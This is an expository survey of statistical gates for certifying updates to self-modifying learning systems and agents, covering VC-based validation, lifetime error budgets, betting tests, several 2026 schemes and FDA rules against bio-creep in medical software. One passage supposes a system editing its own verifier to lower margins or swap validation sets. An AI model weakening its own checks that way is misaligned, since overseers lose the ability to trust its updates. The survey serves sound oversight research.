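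Write $R(h)$ for the true error of predictor $h$, its expected error over the distribution $D$, and $\hat R_V(h)$ for its error on the validation set $V$. If a family $G$ has VC dimension at most $K$ and $V$ contains $n$ independent cases, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|R(h) - \hat R_V(h)| \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } h \in G,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is about $c\sqrt{(K+\ln(1/\delta))/n}$ for some constant $c$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is called uniform convergence.

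A useful capacity limit excludes policies like $\tilde K$, which acts properly only in the states its test visited. A family with one such policy for every possible record of $n$ states has VC dimension $n$, so $\varepsilon$ would be too large to guarantee anything.

### The two gates and the proof

Before drawing the validation set, the evaluator chooses $G$ and calculates $\varepsilon$. The evaluator also sets a margin $\tau \geq 0$, the smallest true improvement that an accepted update should bring. The starting predictor must belong to $G$. An update from $h_{\text{old}}$ to $h_{\text{new}}$ then has to pass both gates:

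$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}}) \leq \hat R_V(h_{\text{old}}) - (2\varepsilon + \tau),$$

$$H_{\text{new}} \subseteq G, \qquad \mathrm{VC}(G) \leq K.$$

Here $H_{\text{new}}$ is the entire class of predictors the system can choose from after the update. The capacity gate checks this class, so it also covers predictors the system could reach by further training.

Suppose uniform convergence holds on the validation set that the evaluator drew. Then for every accepted update,

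$$R(h_{\text{new}}) \leq \hat R_V(h_{\text{new}}) + \varepsilon \leq \hat R_V(h_{\text{old}}) - \varepsilon - \tau \leq R(h_{\text{old}}) - \tau.$$

The first inequality allows for the new predictor being worse than its validation score, the second is the validation gate, and the last allows for the old predictor being better than its score. The $2\varepsilon$ in the gate covers both discrepancies, so each accepted update lowers the true error by at least $\tau$.

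The probability of failure stays at $\delta$ however many updates the system tries, because chance enters only once, when the evaluator draws the validation set. If that set represents all of $G$ to within $\varepsilon$, the chain of inequalities holds for every pair of predictors in $G$, even if the proposer had read every validation case before choosing them. Dwork and colleagues make the same point about families of bounded complexity, and developed their methods for analysts who will not accept such a restriction.

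### At most ten updates, and usually fewer

Since each accepted update lowers the true error by at least $\tau$, the number of accepted updates cannot exceed

$$\frac{R(h_0) - R^*}{\tau},$$

where $R(h_0)$ is the starting error and $R^*$ is the lowest error of any predictor in $G$. If the starting error is 0.30, the best reachable error is 0.10 and $\tau = 0.02$, the limit is ten.

The validation gate makes the actual limit lower, because each update must reduce the measured error by $2\varepsilon + \tau$, while the measured error can fall by at most $R(h_0) - R^* + 2\varepsilon$ in total. In this example, ten updates could pass only if $\varepsilon$ were zero. Suppose $G$ contains a million predictors, which gives it a VC dimension of at most 19. For a finite family, Hoeffding's bound gives an explicit $\varepsilon$, so the requirements at $\delta = 0.05$ are easy to calculate.

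| Validation cases | $\varepsilon$ | Required fall in measured error | Most updates that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134 | 0.256 | 0.531 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.094 | 0.207 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.079 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.026 | 7 |

With 134 cases, the gate would reject even a perfect replacement for a predictor with a measured error of 0.30. With 10,000 cases, it would normally reject an update that lowers the true error from 0.30 to 0.27, although six updates of that size would lower the error to 0.12. The system might therefore never get close to the best predictor in $G$.

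Wang and colleagues do give a second guarantee about the final predictor. If the system always chooses the predictor with the lowest training error in its current class, the final predictor performs nearly as well as the best one in the final class, and the gap shrinks as the training set grows. However, the best predictor in $G$ may lie outside that class.

### The learnability boundary

Wang and colleagues also ask when a self-modifying system can keep any guarantee of this kind. They use the standard "probably approximately correct" (PAC) definition of learning. A family of predictors is PAC learnable if, for any tolerance and any probability of failure, some sample size lets a learner come within that tolerance of the family's best predictor, with at most that probability of failing. The same sample size must work for every data distribution.

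Their theorem states that self-modification preserves this property if and only if the union of all the classes the system can reach has finite VC dimension. If it does, one large sample represents every reachable predictor well, as in the Two-Gate proof.

The other direction follows from a classical argument. If the dimension is infinite, then for any sample size $m$ there are $2m$ cases that the reachable predictors can label in every possible way. Suppose all $2m$ cases are equally likely and their correct labels are set by coin flips. A learner with $m$ examples has seen at most half the cases and can only guess on the rest, so its expected error is at least one quarter, even though some reachable predictor is right on all $2m$ cases. Since this holds for every $m$, no sample size is enough for every distribution.

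The boundary has to apply to the union of the classes, because the union can be large even when each class is small. If a system runs one fixed program at a time, each class has one member and a VC dimension of 0. But if the system can rewrite itself into any program, the union has infinite VC dimension. An early version of the paper stated the boundary in terms of the largest single class, which this system would satisfy. The version Wang and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 uses the union.

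A system that crosses the boundary loses a guarantee that covers every possible distribution, but it may still learn well on the distribution it actually meets. Large neural networks often generalize well with far more capacity than such guarantees allow. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this in the early version, but argued that the risk builds up over hundreds of expansions. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the boundary to safety training and argues that after unlimited growth in capacity, a finite amount of corrective feedback may no longer generalize. That could happen, but the theorem does not show that it is likely.

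### Two simulations

The early version also reports two simulations, which the published version omits. In one, a logistic classifier's capacity increased in steps, with polynomial features from degree 0 up to degree 30. Wang and colleagues used 150 training cases, 60 validation cases and 1,000 test cases, flipped 35% of the labels, and repeated it with five random seeds. A "destructive" policy accepted any increase in capacity that did not raise the training error. It ended with a test error of 0.409, compared with 0.350 under the Two-Gate rule.

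This is weak evidence for the capacity gate. The destructive policy ignored validation error, so any sensible validation check might have produced much of the difference. The cap was also 31, which is the capacity at degree 30 if each degree adds one coefficient, as in the polynomial example. In that case, the cap could never have rejected an update.

The simulation also did not meet the theorem's conditions. Wang and colleagues set the constant $c$ to 0.10, which gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.075. With 60 cases and an error rate near 0.4, the measured error of even a single predictor fixed in advance would differ from its true error by more than $\varepsilon$ about a quarter of the time.

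The other simulation kept the degree at 5 and varied the amount of training, with 500 training cases and 20 seeds. One policy stopped when the sum of the step sizes reached 2.5, which takes 250 steps at the initial rate, while the other ran for 50,000 steps. Stopping early kept the gap between test and training error small, but a small gap does not imply a low error, since a classifier that has learned nothing also has a small gap.

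### Where the assumptions are hard to meet

The capacity bound is the hardest requirement for modern systems to meet. For common neural networks, known bounds on the VC dimension grow slightly faster than the number of adjustable weights. With a billion weights, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.03 would require about a trillion validation cases, even with $c = 1$ and the logarithmic factors ignored. If the system can change its architecture, the theorem needs a bound for the union of all the networks it can reach, so a separate bound for each network is not enough.

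An evaluator can get a usable bound by freezing the network and letting the system edit only something small. Suppose an agent can rewrite only a 100-token instruction (a token is a word or part of a word) and has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are then at most $50{,}000^{100}$ possible instructions. Hoeffding's bound depends on this number only through its logarithm, so about 600,000 validation cases are enough for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.03. With a 10-token instruction, about 62,000 are enough. Everything else that affects the agent's behavior, including its tools and stored memories, has to stay fixed, or its possible variations have to be counted in the size of the family.

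The theorem also fits agents poorly because it assumes supervised prediction, with independent cases from one fixed distribution and an error on each case that depends only on the case and the predictor. A bank of complete chores can come close to meeting these conditions if each run starts from an independently drawn kitchen, but a bank of single decisions cannot, because a new policy changes which states the robot reaches. The guarantee also does not cover new kinds of chore that the household gives the robot after an update.

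The system must also be unable to weaken the gates. Wang and colleagues require that the acceptance rule either cannot change or can change only in ways that keep every reachable predictor inside $G$. A system that could edit its own verifier might lower the margin, replace the validation set or raise the capacity limit. The theorem assumes this cannot happen, so the evaluator has to enforce it some other way, such as by running the gate on a machine the system cannot write to.

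## Statistical Gödel Machines: limiting errors over a series of updates

The Two-Gate rule lets a system reuse one validation set but restricts the predictors it may try. A system that draws fresh test cases for every decision doesn't need that restriction, but its overall chance of error still grows with each update. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance of any false acceptance over the system's whole life. The name refers to an older design that required a proof for every change. Wu, Yin and colleagues have revised the paper and added experiments since the first version in October 2025.

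### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with a problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as expected total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that doing so now has higher utility than continuing with the current program.

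If the machine kept its current code, it would go on searching for other rewrites, so the proof must also account for any it might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that an accepted rewrite is globally optimal, given the utility function and consistent axioms. The machine would accept a small gain that ruled out a larger one only if it had proved that waiting was worth less.

The axioms can include probabilities and the proof can be about expected utility, so randomness is no obstacle in principle. The difficulty is finding proofs. Some are easy to find, such as a proof that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the short time it takes to install. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass up some real improvements, and limited time makes it pass up more. In practice,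 nobody can prove that further training will make a network better at recognizing photographs, because there are no axioms for what photographs look like.

### An error budget for a lifetime of updates

Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. At attempt $k$, the evaluator compares the incumbent $K_k$ with a candidate $K'_k$ on the same fresh cases. The candidate's true gain is $g_k = \mu(K'_k) - \mu(K_k)$. A false acceptance means adopting a candidate with $g_k \leq 0$, so adopting an update that changes nothing also counts.

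Before each test, the evaluator sets a level $\alpha_k$, the highest permitted probability of accepting a candidate that has no true gain. The levels for all attempts must add up to no more than a total budget $\delta$. One suitable choice is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the first three levels are 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042, and the tenth is 0.00045. Because $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}$, the first $n$ levels add up to $\delta\left(1 - \frac{1}{n+1}\right)$. The total never reaches $\delta$, so the system can keep testing candidates indefinitely.

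The theorem follows from adding up the chances of error:

$$\Pr[\text{any false acceptance}] \;\leq\; \sum_{k} \Pr[\text{false acceptance at attempt } k] \;\leq\; \sum_k \alpha_k \;\leq\; \delta.$$

The first inequality holds even if the attempts depend on one another. The second requires each test to be valid given everything that happened before it. The evaluator can ensure this by drawing the test cases after the candidate is fixed, so the proposer may study every earlier result.

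If no false acceptance occurs, every accepted update raises performance and every rejection leaves it unchanged. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, performance never falls. This guarantee requires the same score and the same distribution of cases throughout, and the system must install exactly the policy that passed. It would fail for a non-inferiority test, because the losses it permits could add up. Earlier work on approving updates to medical software had already limited the chance of any bad approval over an unlimited series of updates.

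This guarantee is weaker than Schmidhuber's. The test compares the candidate only with the incumbent, so an accepted update can raise performance and still lead the search away from something better. The system also cannot rewrite all of itself, because Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the budget in a layer that candidates cannot change. Failed attempts also use up budget, and restarting the system must not reset $k$.

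### A test that stays valid at any stopping time

An evaluator would like to stop testing as soon as the result is clear, but with an ordinary test, each extra look at the data is another chance for a lucky streak to appear significant. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. The paper reviews a family of tests, based on betting, that remain valid when the data are checked repeatedly.

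Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on the candidate in every case. Let $X_i$ be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on case $i$, and let $\lambda$ be the fraction of the money that the gambler stakes each time, with $0 \leq \lambda < 1$. After $n$ cases the gambler's wealth is

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda X_i).$$

For pass-or-fail scores and $\lambda = 0.5$, a win for the candidate multiplies the wealth by 1.5, a loss multiplies it by 0.5, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, wins are no more likely than losses and the gambler cannot expect to make money. A large gain is therefore evidence that the candidate is better. The gate accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha = 0.05$.

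Suppose the kitchen robot's candidate wins the first two chores on which the policies differ, loses the third, and wins all the rest.

| Chore | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | win | win | loss | win | win | win | win | win | win | win | win |
| Wealth | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 | 8.54 | 12.81 | 19.22 | 28.83 |

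The gate accepts the candidate after the eleventh of these chores.

To see why the error is at most $\alpha$, suppose the candidate is useless and the gambler stops on reaching $1/\alpha$. No bet was favorable, so the gambler's average final wealth is at most 1. If the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability $p$, those runs alone contribute at least $p/\alpha$ to the average, so $p \leq \alpha$. This result, Ville's inequality, bounds the chance of ever reaching the threshold, so the evaluator can check after every case and stop at any time.

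This flexibility requires more evidence. A candidate with no losses needs eight wins at $\alpha = 0.05$, compared with five for a sign test whose sample size is fixed in advance. Under the error budget with $\delta = 0.05$, it needs 10 straight wins at the first attempt and 19 at the tenth.

The choice of $\lambda$ also matters, because large bets make money quickly when the candidate is much better but tend to lose money when its advantage is small. An evaluator can divide the starting money among several values of $\lambda$ and add up the resulting amounts. Keeping only the most successful of several bets would invalidate the test.

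### What the budget prevented in simulations

Wu and colleagues tested the budget on a program that estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into intervals. The policy is the number of intervals, chosen from seven settings between 8 and 64. The test cases are 36 curves with known areas, and the program solves a case if its error is at most $10^{-3}$. With so few combinations, they could calculate every candidate's true gain.

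The simulation had 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. Every run started with a setting of 16 intervals, and each round introduced a candidate setting near the current one. Eight paired evaluations first screened the candidate against the current setting. One rule accepted any candidate that did better in this screening, while two others sent it on to a betting test with up to 1,024 more pairs.

| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Cases solved at the end | Paired evaluations per run |
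|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Betting test at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Betting test with error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Screening alone was unreliable, and every run with a false acceptance included an update that made the program worse. The budget prevented all of these errors but used about 8.9 times as many paired evaluations. An ordinary 5% test, repeated for each candidate, did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations, so the benefit came from careful testing rather than the budget. With no errors in 2,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2%. At a stricter tolerance of $10^{-4}$, even screening alone made no false acceptances and reached the same final score as the other two.

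In a second set of simulations, keeping to the error budget meant rejecting useful updates. Wu and colleagues generated synthetic candidate updates with a strong gain of 0.25 or 0.10, a smaller gain of 0.05, no effect, or a loss of 0.10. Performance started at zero and changed by the true gain of each accepted update.

| Strong gain | Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Useful updates accepted per run | Final performance |
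|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% each time | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | Error budget | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 5% each time | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | Error budget | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.03 |

Almost all the errors the budget prevented were acceptances of updates with no effect. The 5% test accepted a harmful update in at most one run in 2,000 in each setting. When the strong gain was 0.10, the budget therefore lost about three quarters of the improvement and added almost no protection from harm. The case for a budget is stronger over a much longer series, because repeated 5% tests allow up to five false acceptances for every 100 useless candidates on average.

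### An image classifier with one update accepted and one refused

Wu and colleagues also tried the procedure on a real network, the small image classifier ResNet-18. They used ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. After training the first incumbent, they made three copies and trained each further at a different learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps. The copy that did best on development images became the candidate.

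The test used 25,000 draws, with replacement, from a separate pool of 49,968 images. The candidate alone was right on 3,941 draws and the incumbent alone on 954. An exact sign test at level 0.025 accepted the candidate, which then became the incumbent and the starting point for three more copies. The best of these was 0.43 percentage points ahead of the new incumbent on the development images. In 25,000 new draws, it alone was right on 401 and the incumbent alone on 405, so the gate rejected it.

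A final check used 12,804 images not used in either decision. The original network scored 65.4%, while the accepted and refused candidates both scored about 77.4%. The refused candidate was therefore not harmful, but the system lost almost nothing by refusing it. An ordinary 5% test would have made the same two decisions. The run shows that the whole procedure can work on a real network, but two decisions are too few to estimate how often it makes mistakes. Each test took only about 32 seconds, while the training took more than four hours.

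In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues also no longer count the apparent improvements from older experiments on CIFAR-10 (another image benchmark) and a simulated lunar lander as certified, because the confidence bounds they had plotted did not rule out a gain of zero.

### What a fixed pool certifies

Both ImageNet-100 tests drew from the same pool, although the second candidate came after the result of the first test. The second test is still valid, but only for accuracy on the pool. Once both networks are fixed, each of the $m$ images in the pool has a fixed difference in score, $d_j$, equal to $-1$, 0 or 1, whether or not anyone has calculated it. A new random draw picks each image with probability $1/m$, so its expected result is

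$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j,$$

which is exactly the difference in accuracy on the whole pool. Earlier results may have influenced the candidate, but they cannot influence the new draws.

The test would also certify a system that had memorized the correct label of every image in the pool, even if it did no better than before on new photographs. Certifying accuracy on new photographs requires a fresh sample of them for each decision. Overfitting to the pool was a minor concern for the first candidate, because nobody had used the pool to develop it and it also gained 12 points on the separate images. The concern grows with every candidate that learns from results on the pool.

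This kind of certificate is a finite-bank guarantee with a small chance of error, which the evaluator could remove by scoring the whole pool. The first test's 25,000 draws covered 19,661 different images, so this would have meant scoring about two and a half times as many images.

### Why later improvements are harder to accept

The budget sets a stricter level for each new attempt, so a candidate that would have passed early may fail later. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance of accepting a candidate with a true gain of 0.10 when each result is a win or a loss and the evaluator can use at most 512 cases. The last column shows the highest chance any test could achieve with the same level and number of cases.

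| Level | Their betting test | Best possible test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% each time | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| Budget, 1st attempt | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Budget, 10th attempt | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Budget, 40th attempt | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Part of the weakness comes from their choice of bet, $\lambda = 0.2$. At that value, wealth tends to grow only if the true gain is above about 0.101, so a candidate with a gain of 0.10 needs some luck to pass. But the last column shows that even a perfect choice of test could not rescue the tenth attempt with only 512 cases.

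Collecting more cases raises the chance of accepting a real gain. For a fixed-sample Hoeffding test, Wu and colleagues derive the same sample size that Zhang and colleagues' formula gives for a single slice with no tolerance. For an 80% chance of accepting a gain of 0.10, about 1,800 cases are enough at the 5% level, 3,300 at the tenth attempt and 5,800 at the thousandth. The requirement grows slowly with the number of attempts, but halving the gain quadruples it. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also add up error limits over a series of updates. They point out that a system near the maximum score has only small gains left to find, so certifying them can take more and more cases.

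If the number of cases per attempt never increases, acceptances eventually stop. Wu and colleagues prove this for win-or-loss results with at most $N$ cases per attempt. Any sequence of results is at most $2^N$ times as likely for a good candidate as for one with zero gain, so the good candidate passes with probability at most $2^N\alpha_k$. Summing these probabilities over all attempts gives at most $2^N\delta$ expected acceptances. This bound is finite, but for $N = 512$ it is far too large to be useful for predicting when acceptances will stop.

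In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for gates that judge safety from measurements whose values overlap for safe and unsafe changes. If the permitted error falls like $1/k^p$ with $p > 1$, the expected number of safe changes accepted is finite. The theorem does not cover some schedules in which the error falls more slowly, but Scrivens also gives a limit for any fixed number of attempts. Suppose the average measurements for safe and unsafe changes are one standard deviation apart, and the error rates over a million attempts add up to 1. The gate can then accept at most about 87 safe changes on average, even if every proposal is safe. A gate that requires a sound proof of safety is not subject to this limit, because its error rate is zero.

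### PACE: a limit for each candidate only

Several schemes from 2026 change parts of this design. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) drops the error limit for the whole run and applies a betting test to each candidate at the 5% level. Later candidates are then no harder to accept than earlier ones, but the expected number of false acceptances can grow with the number of candidates.

ZayxShawn tested the method on small language models while a second model repeatedly edited their instructions. In one experiment, the instructions for solving school mathematics problems contained a deliberately harmful line, and removing it was the only large improvement available. A "greedy" rule that kept any edit with a higher score on 40 development problems accepted about three edits per run. When checked on a separate set of problems, 30% to 42% of these were false acceptances. PACE accepted only the real improvement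 in all five runs and used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

In another experiment there was no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied randomly. The greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run. An ordinary paired test with a fixed sample size performed about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit came from requiring evidence of improvement rather than from the betting.

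The 5% limit is also less reliable than it looks, because PACE reuses the same 40 problems for every candidate. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem does not cover this reuse, and relies on the experiments instead.

### SEA: a slower schedule and a correction for shift

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, presents SEA, a larger system that includes a gate based on Wu and colleagues' method. It keeps a total error budget but sets

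$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{Z\,k\,\ln^2(k+1)}, \qquad Z \approx 3.39.$$

After about 50 attempts, these levels are higher than $\delta/[k(k+1)]$, and by the thousandth they are about six times as high. The gate also subtracts an allowance in case an update changes the situations the agent meets. It accepts a candidate if the resulting lower bound on the gain is above a small negative tolerance, so it can accept slight losses. Sengupta says nobody has proved the combination safe when the agent generates its own proposals and influences its own data.

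The reported results do not test this gate. Sengupta switched it off for those runs because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for the other scheduled components together. On 52 software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, SEA without the gate raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. In a separate run with only the gate switched on, it accepted no edits. The agent was therefore the same as the one that had solved 29 problems, but it solved 36. That difference of seven is larger than either reported improvement, so the improvements could be due to chance.

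### "Pay Once, Certify Every Round": a whole batch on a fixed table

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, accept the restriction to a fixed set of tasks and use it to reduce the amount of evaluation needed. Their method, BranchCert, considers a batch of candidates in each round. Each score is an entry in a table of programs and tasks, and the method reads entries until it identifies a candidate that meets the requirements or establishes that none does. All candidates are compared with the same incumbent scores, so the evaluator computes those only once.

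BranchCert scores the tasks in random order without repeating any. Each new score leaves less of the table unknown, and once the method has read the whole table, the answer is exact. BranchCert also divides one error level across all rounds, but because a full reading is exact, a strict level in a later round can never make a good candidate impossible to accept. At worst, the evaluator has to score the whole table.

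A second version uses scores from earlier rounds to predict the new scores, then applies the betting test to the prediction errors. Poor predictions may require scoring more test items, but they do not weaken the guarantee, because the method fixes its predictions before drawing the random order.

In the main experiment, the language model Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own instructions in six series of eight rounds. To qualify, a candidate had to gain at least 2 percentage points on 1,500 mathematics problems and lose no more than 2 on 1,500 general-knowledge questions. Each round's table held the scores of eight candidates and the incumbent on every question, for 27,000 entries in total. BranchCert with predictions read 19.4% of the table on average, compared with 39.9% for a method that assumed the worst about every unread score. BranchCert with predictions made no wrong decisions in 384 replays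 of the recorded rounds. A common shortcut is to accept the first candidate that beats the incumbent on three random mathematics problems without doing worse on a similarly small sample of general-knowledge questions. This shortcut chose an unqualified candidate in 57.8% of replays.

The certificate covers only the tasks in the table, so Wang and colleagues also compared the first and last instructions in each series on 500 new mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 1.9. One series gained 13.8 points. The other five gained about 3 on average, including one that accepted no updates and so could not change.

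## Medical software: small permitted losses that add up

An error budget limits the chance of accepting an update that breaks the rule, but not the losses that the rule allows. If each update is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, a long series of correct decisions can end with a much worse system. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Medical software is especially prone to it because manufacturers can update software far more easily than drugs.

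### Why regulators want approval rules

The FDA regulates software that reads scans or predicts disease as a medical device. For years it approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval, and it reviewed any later update separately. This gives up one of the main benefits of machine learning, that a program could learn from the patients it sees after release. But if programs do change often, someone has to check the changes. The UK's medical regulator, the MHRA, says in its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* that AI devices are likely to receive frequent updates and that their behavior can be hard to anticipate or trace.

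In 2019 the FDA proposed a single review of a manufacturer's procedure for changing its software, after which the manufacturer could follow the procedure without further approval. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call such a procedure an automatic algorithmic change protocol (aACP), an acceptance rule that compares each candidate with earlier versions on new patient data. The FDA had not proposed a specific design, so Feng and colleagues compared several. They assumed that a manufacturer might propose any change, even a harmful one, because a supposedly improved version can raise sales or hinder competitors without helping patients.

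### Twenty permitted losses of 0.01

One example is ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. It detected blockages in 87% of the patients who had them (its sensitivity) and cleared 89% of the patients who did not (its specificity).

Suppose a similar program starts with a sensitivity of 0.87, and the manufacturer may adopt any update that a non-inferiority test shows to be no more than 0.02 less sensitive than the version in use. Each of the next 20 updates lowers sensitivity by 0.01.

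| Updates adopted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Loss from previous version | – | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loss from original | – | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The program now misses 33 of every 100 blockages instead of 13, although all 20 decisions were correct by the rule's standard. The rule would have permitted the detection rate to fall to $0.87 - 20 \times 0.02 = 0.47$.

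Testing on more patients does not stop the small losses from adding up. If successive versions disagree on 5% of patients with blockages, a test on about 5,400 such patients will pass each of these updates 95% of the time, and a larger test will pass them more often.

Bio-creep can also happen when every update improves something. Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if no measure falls by more than a margin $\epsilon$ and at least one measure rises. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, an update that lowers sensitivity by 0.025 and raises specificity by 0.0125 is acceptable. A second update that lowers specificity by 0.025 and raises sensitivity by 0.0125 is also acceptable. After both, sensitivity and specificity are each 0.0125 lower than at the start.

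### Approval rules with and without error control

Feng and colleagues compared six rules:

- Blind approves every update.
- Fixed keeps the first version forever.
- Reset tests each candidate against the version in use, at the 5% level.
- Baseline tests each candidate against the original version, at the 5% level.
- aACP-BAC tests each candidate against every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
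- aACP-BABR makes the same comparisons but tolerates more bad approvals when the software is demonstrably improving.

An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version, so the definition covers bio-creep as well as ordinary testing errors. In the simulations, the rule kept the expected bad approval count (BAC) to at most 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps.

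To do this, aACP-BAC tests the candidate against the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. As in the fixed-order testing that Zhang and colleagues describe, every comparison can use the full error level $\alpha_t$, and a bad candidate still passes with probability at most $\alpha_t$. Adding up these probabilities over a window gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{bad approvals in the window}] \;\leq\; \sum_{t \in \text{window}} \alpha_t \;\leq\; 0.2.$$

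Once a test leaves the window, the rule can reuse that test's share of the allowed error. Unlike the levels in a Statistical Gödel Machine, these levels therefore do not have to shrink toward zero, but the guarantee no longer covers the software's whole life. Over 200 steps, the limit would allow two or three bad approvals on average.

The other rule, aACP-BABR, limits a ratio:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{bad approvals}]}{\mathbb{E}[1 + \text{new benchmarks}]} \;\leq\; 0.2.$$

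A benchmark is an approved version that has tested better than the previous benchmark, with no margin for losses. If the software sets an average of four benchmarks in a window, the rule allows one bad approval. A separate limit applies to false benchmarks. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

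Both limits are theorems that assume the patient population stays constant and each individual test is valid. Feng and colleagues ensure the tests are valid by using only data collected after the manufacturer has proposed the candidate.

### How many updates each rule let through

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, with a margin of 0.05 for both sensitivity and specificity. In the first, which lasted 200 steps, the manufacturer kept proposing the alternating trades described above. In the second, which lasted 100 steps, proposals improved for 15 steps, then alternately worsened and improved for ten steps at a time. In the third, which lasted 20 steps, every proposal was meant to be 4 percentage points better than the version in use on both measures. The table gives the average number of approved updates, excluding the first version.

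| Rule | Alternating trades: updates, final sensitivity | Rising and falling: updates, final sensitivity | Large improvements: updates, average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0, 78.8% | 0, 69.7% | 0, 68.2% |
| Blind | Omitted | 98, 71.1% | 18.0, 79.0% |
| Reset | 8.9, 71.5% | 2.7, 80.1% | 3.4, 77.1% |
| Baseline | 1.2, 77.9% | 42.4, 74.9% | 16.2, 77.9% |
| aACP-BAC | 1.0, 77.8% | 1.9, 79.9% | 3.0, 75.3% |
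| aACP-BABR | 0.9, 77.7% | 1.9, 79.9% | 3.0, 75.7% |

With alternating trades, Reset approved about nine updates, and sensitivity fell by seven points and specificity by a similar amount. The two rules with error control usually approved one trade and refused the next, which would have left both measures below the original. Baseline also prevented most of the decline here. It did badly in the second simulation because it approved versions that were better than the original but worse than the one in use.

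The third simulation shows how much performance error control gives up when every proposed update is good. aACP-BAC approved 3.0 good updates and Blind approved 18, but these counts exaggerate the difference. Three gains of four points raise sensitivity from 68% to 80%, and every rule except Fixed ended at about 80%, so most of Blind's later approvals can't have added much. The average over the whole run is a better measure because it also reflects how soon the improvements arrived. On that average, aACP-BAC was about two points behind Reset and four behind Blind.

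In another simulation, the manufacturer retrained the same model on a growing set of patients. Blind approved 38 updates in 40 steps and aACP-BAC only 2.2, yet both ended with a sensitivity of about 95%. A cautious rule can catch up because improvements too small for a test to detect add up until the latest candidate is clearly better. In the meantime, though, patients have worse software. Sensitivity over the run averaged 82.5% under aACP-BAC and 92.2% under Blind.

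### Three ways to stop the decline

Testing against a fixed reference, as Baseline does, is the simplest remedy. In the example with 20 losses, the third update would be 0.03 below the original and would normally fail. But the reference does not rise when the software improves, so if sensitivity goes from 0.87 to 0.95, a later update that drops it to 0.86 is still within 0.02 of the original. Testing against every approved version fixes this, because the floor for each measure is then the best approved score minus the margin.

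A manufacturer could instead set a cumulative margin, a total loss that all updates together may not exceed. If update $k$ may lose at most $\tau_k$ and no test makes an error, then after $n$ updates

$$\mu(K_n) \;\geq\; \mu(K_0) - \sum_{k=1}^{n}\tau_k.$$

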